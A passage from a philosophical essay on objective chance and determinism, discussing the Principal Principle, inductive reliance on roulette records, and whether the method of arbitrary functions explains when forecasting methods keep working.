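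The Principal Principle seems to do better, because it applies directly to a single case. If Jolie's chance of cancer was 0.87, she should have been 87% confident that she would get it. But nobody knew her chance. If the outcome was already fixed, her chance was 1 or 0, and without knowing which, she could only have averaged the two, weighting each by how likely she thought it was. That gives 0.87 if she went by the records. If the outcome was not fixed, she would have had to average over many possible chances, with the records still her main evidence. In both cases her confidence should have depended on the records and on whether she had reason to think she was unlike the women in them, so determinism would make no difference to her decision.

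### Why should a successful method keep working?

A gambler who has seen a wheel stop on black in about half of 10,000 spins expects the same of the next 10,000. Höltgen treats this as an assumption people have to make to predict anything. Someone who believes in objective chance can say that the wheel has a one-half chance of stopping on black, which would explain the past results and give a reason to expect similar ones. Popper, in a passage that Lyon quotes, argues this way about a gas that never goes back into its bottle, and Emery argues similarly about mugs that stay broken.

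However, the gambler has to rely on induction whether or not the world is deterministic. If it isn't, the gambler must assume that the chance will be the same tomorrow, and past results support this only if the future resembles the past. If it is, the gambler must assume instead that croupiers will keep spinning the wheel at a similar spread of speeds.

But the objection does identify something missing from Höltgen's account, which is that past calibration doesn't show which changes would make the record a bad guide. Suppose a casino hires a new croupier. Someone who knows only the record has to guess whether it still applies. Someone who also knows how the wheel works can use the method of arbitrary functions to show that about half of the spins can be expected to be black for almost any smooth spread of speeds. They know that this result is robust in Lyon's sense, so they can expect it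 to hold if the new croupier has a stronger arm, but not if a machine gives the wheel the same speed every time.

In *Determinism and Indeterminism*, Werndl argues that the spread of starting speeds must also be a physical fact about how croupiers spin the wheel, because people's credences can't explain what the wheel does. If so, a full explanation of why forecasts succeed must include objective facts about both the wheel and the croupier. Höltgen doesn't deny that such facts exist, and says that good predictors rely on structure in the relationship between what people measure and what happens. Even a forecaster who stays neutral about determinism is therefore committed to a claim about the world. Whether the structure amounts to objective chance is partly the verbal question Gallow describes. A forecaster can leave that open too, but still has to find out what the structure is to know when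 a method is likely to fail.
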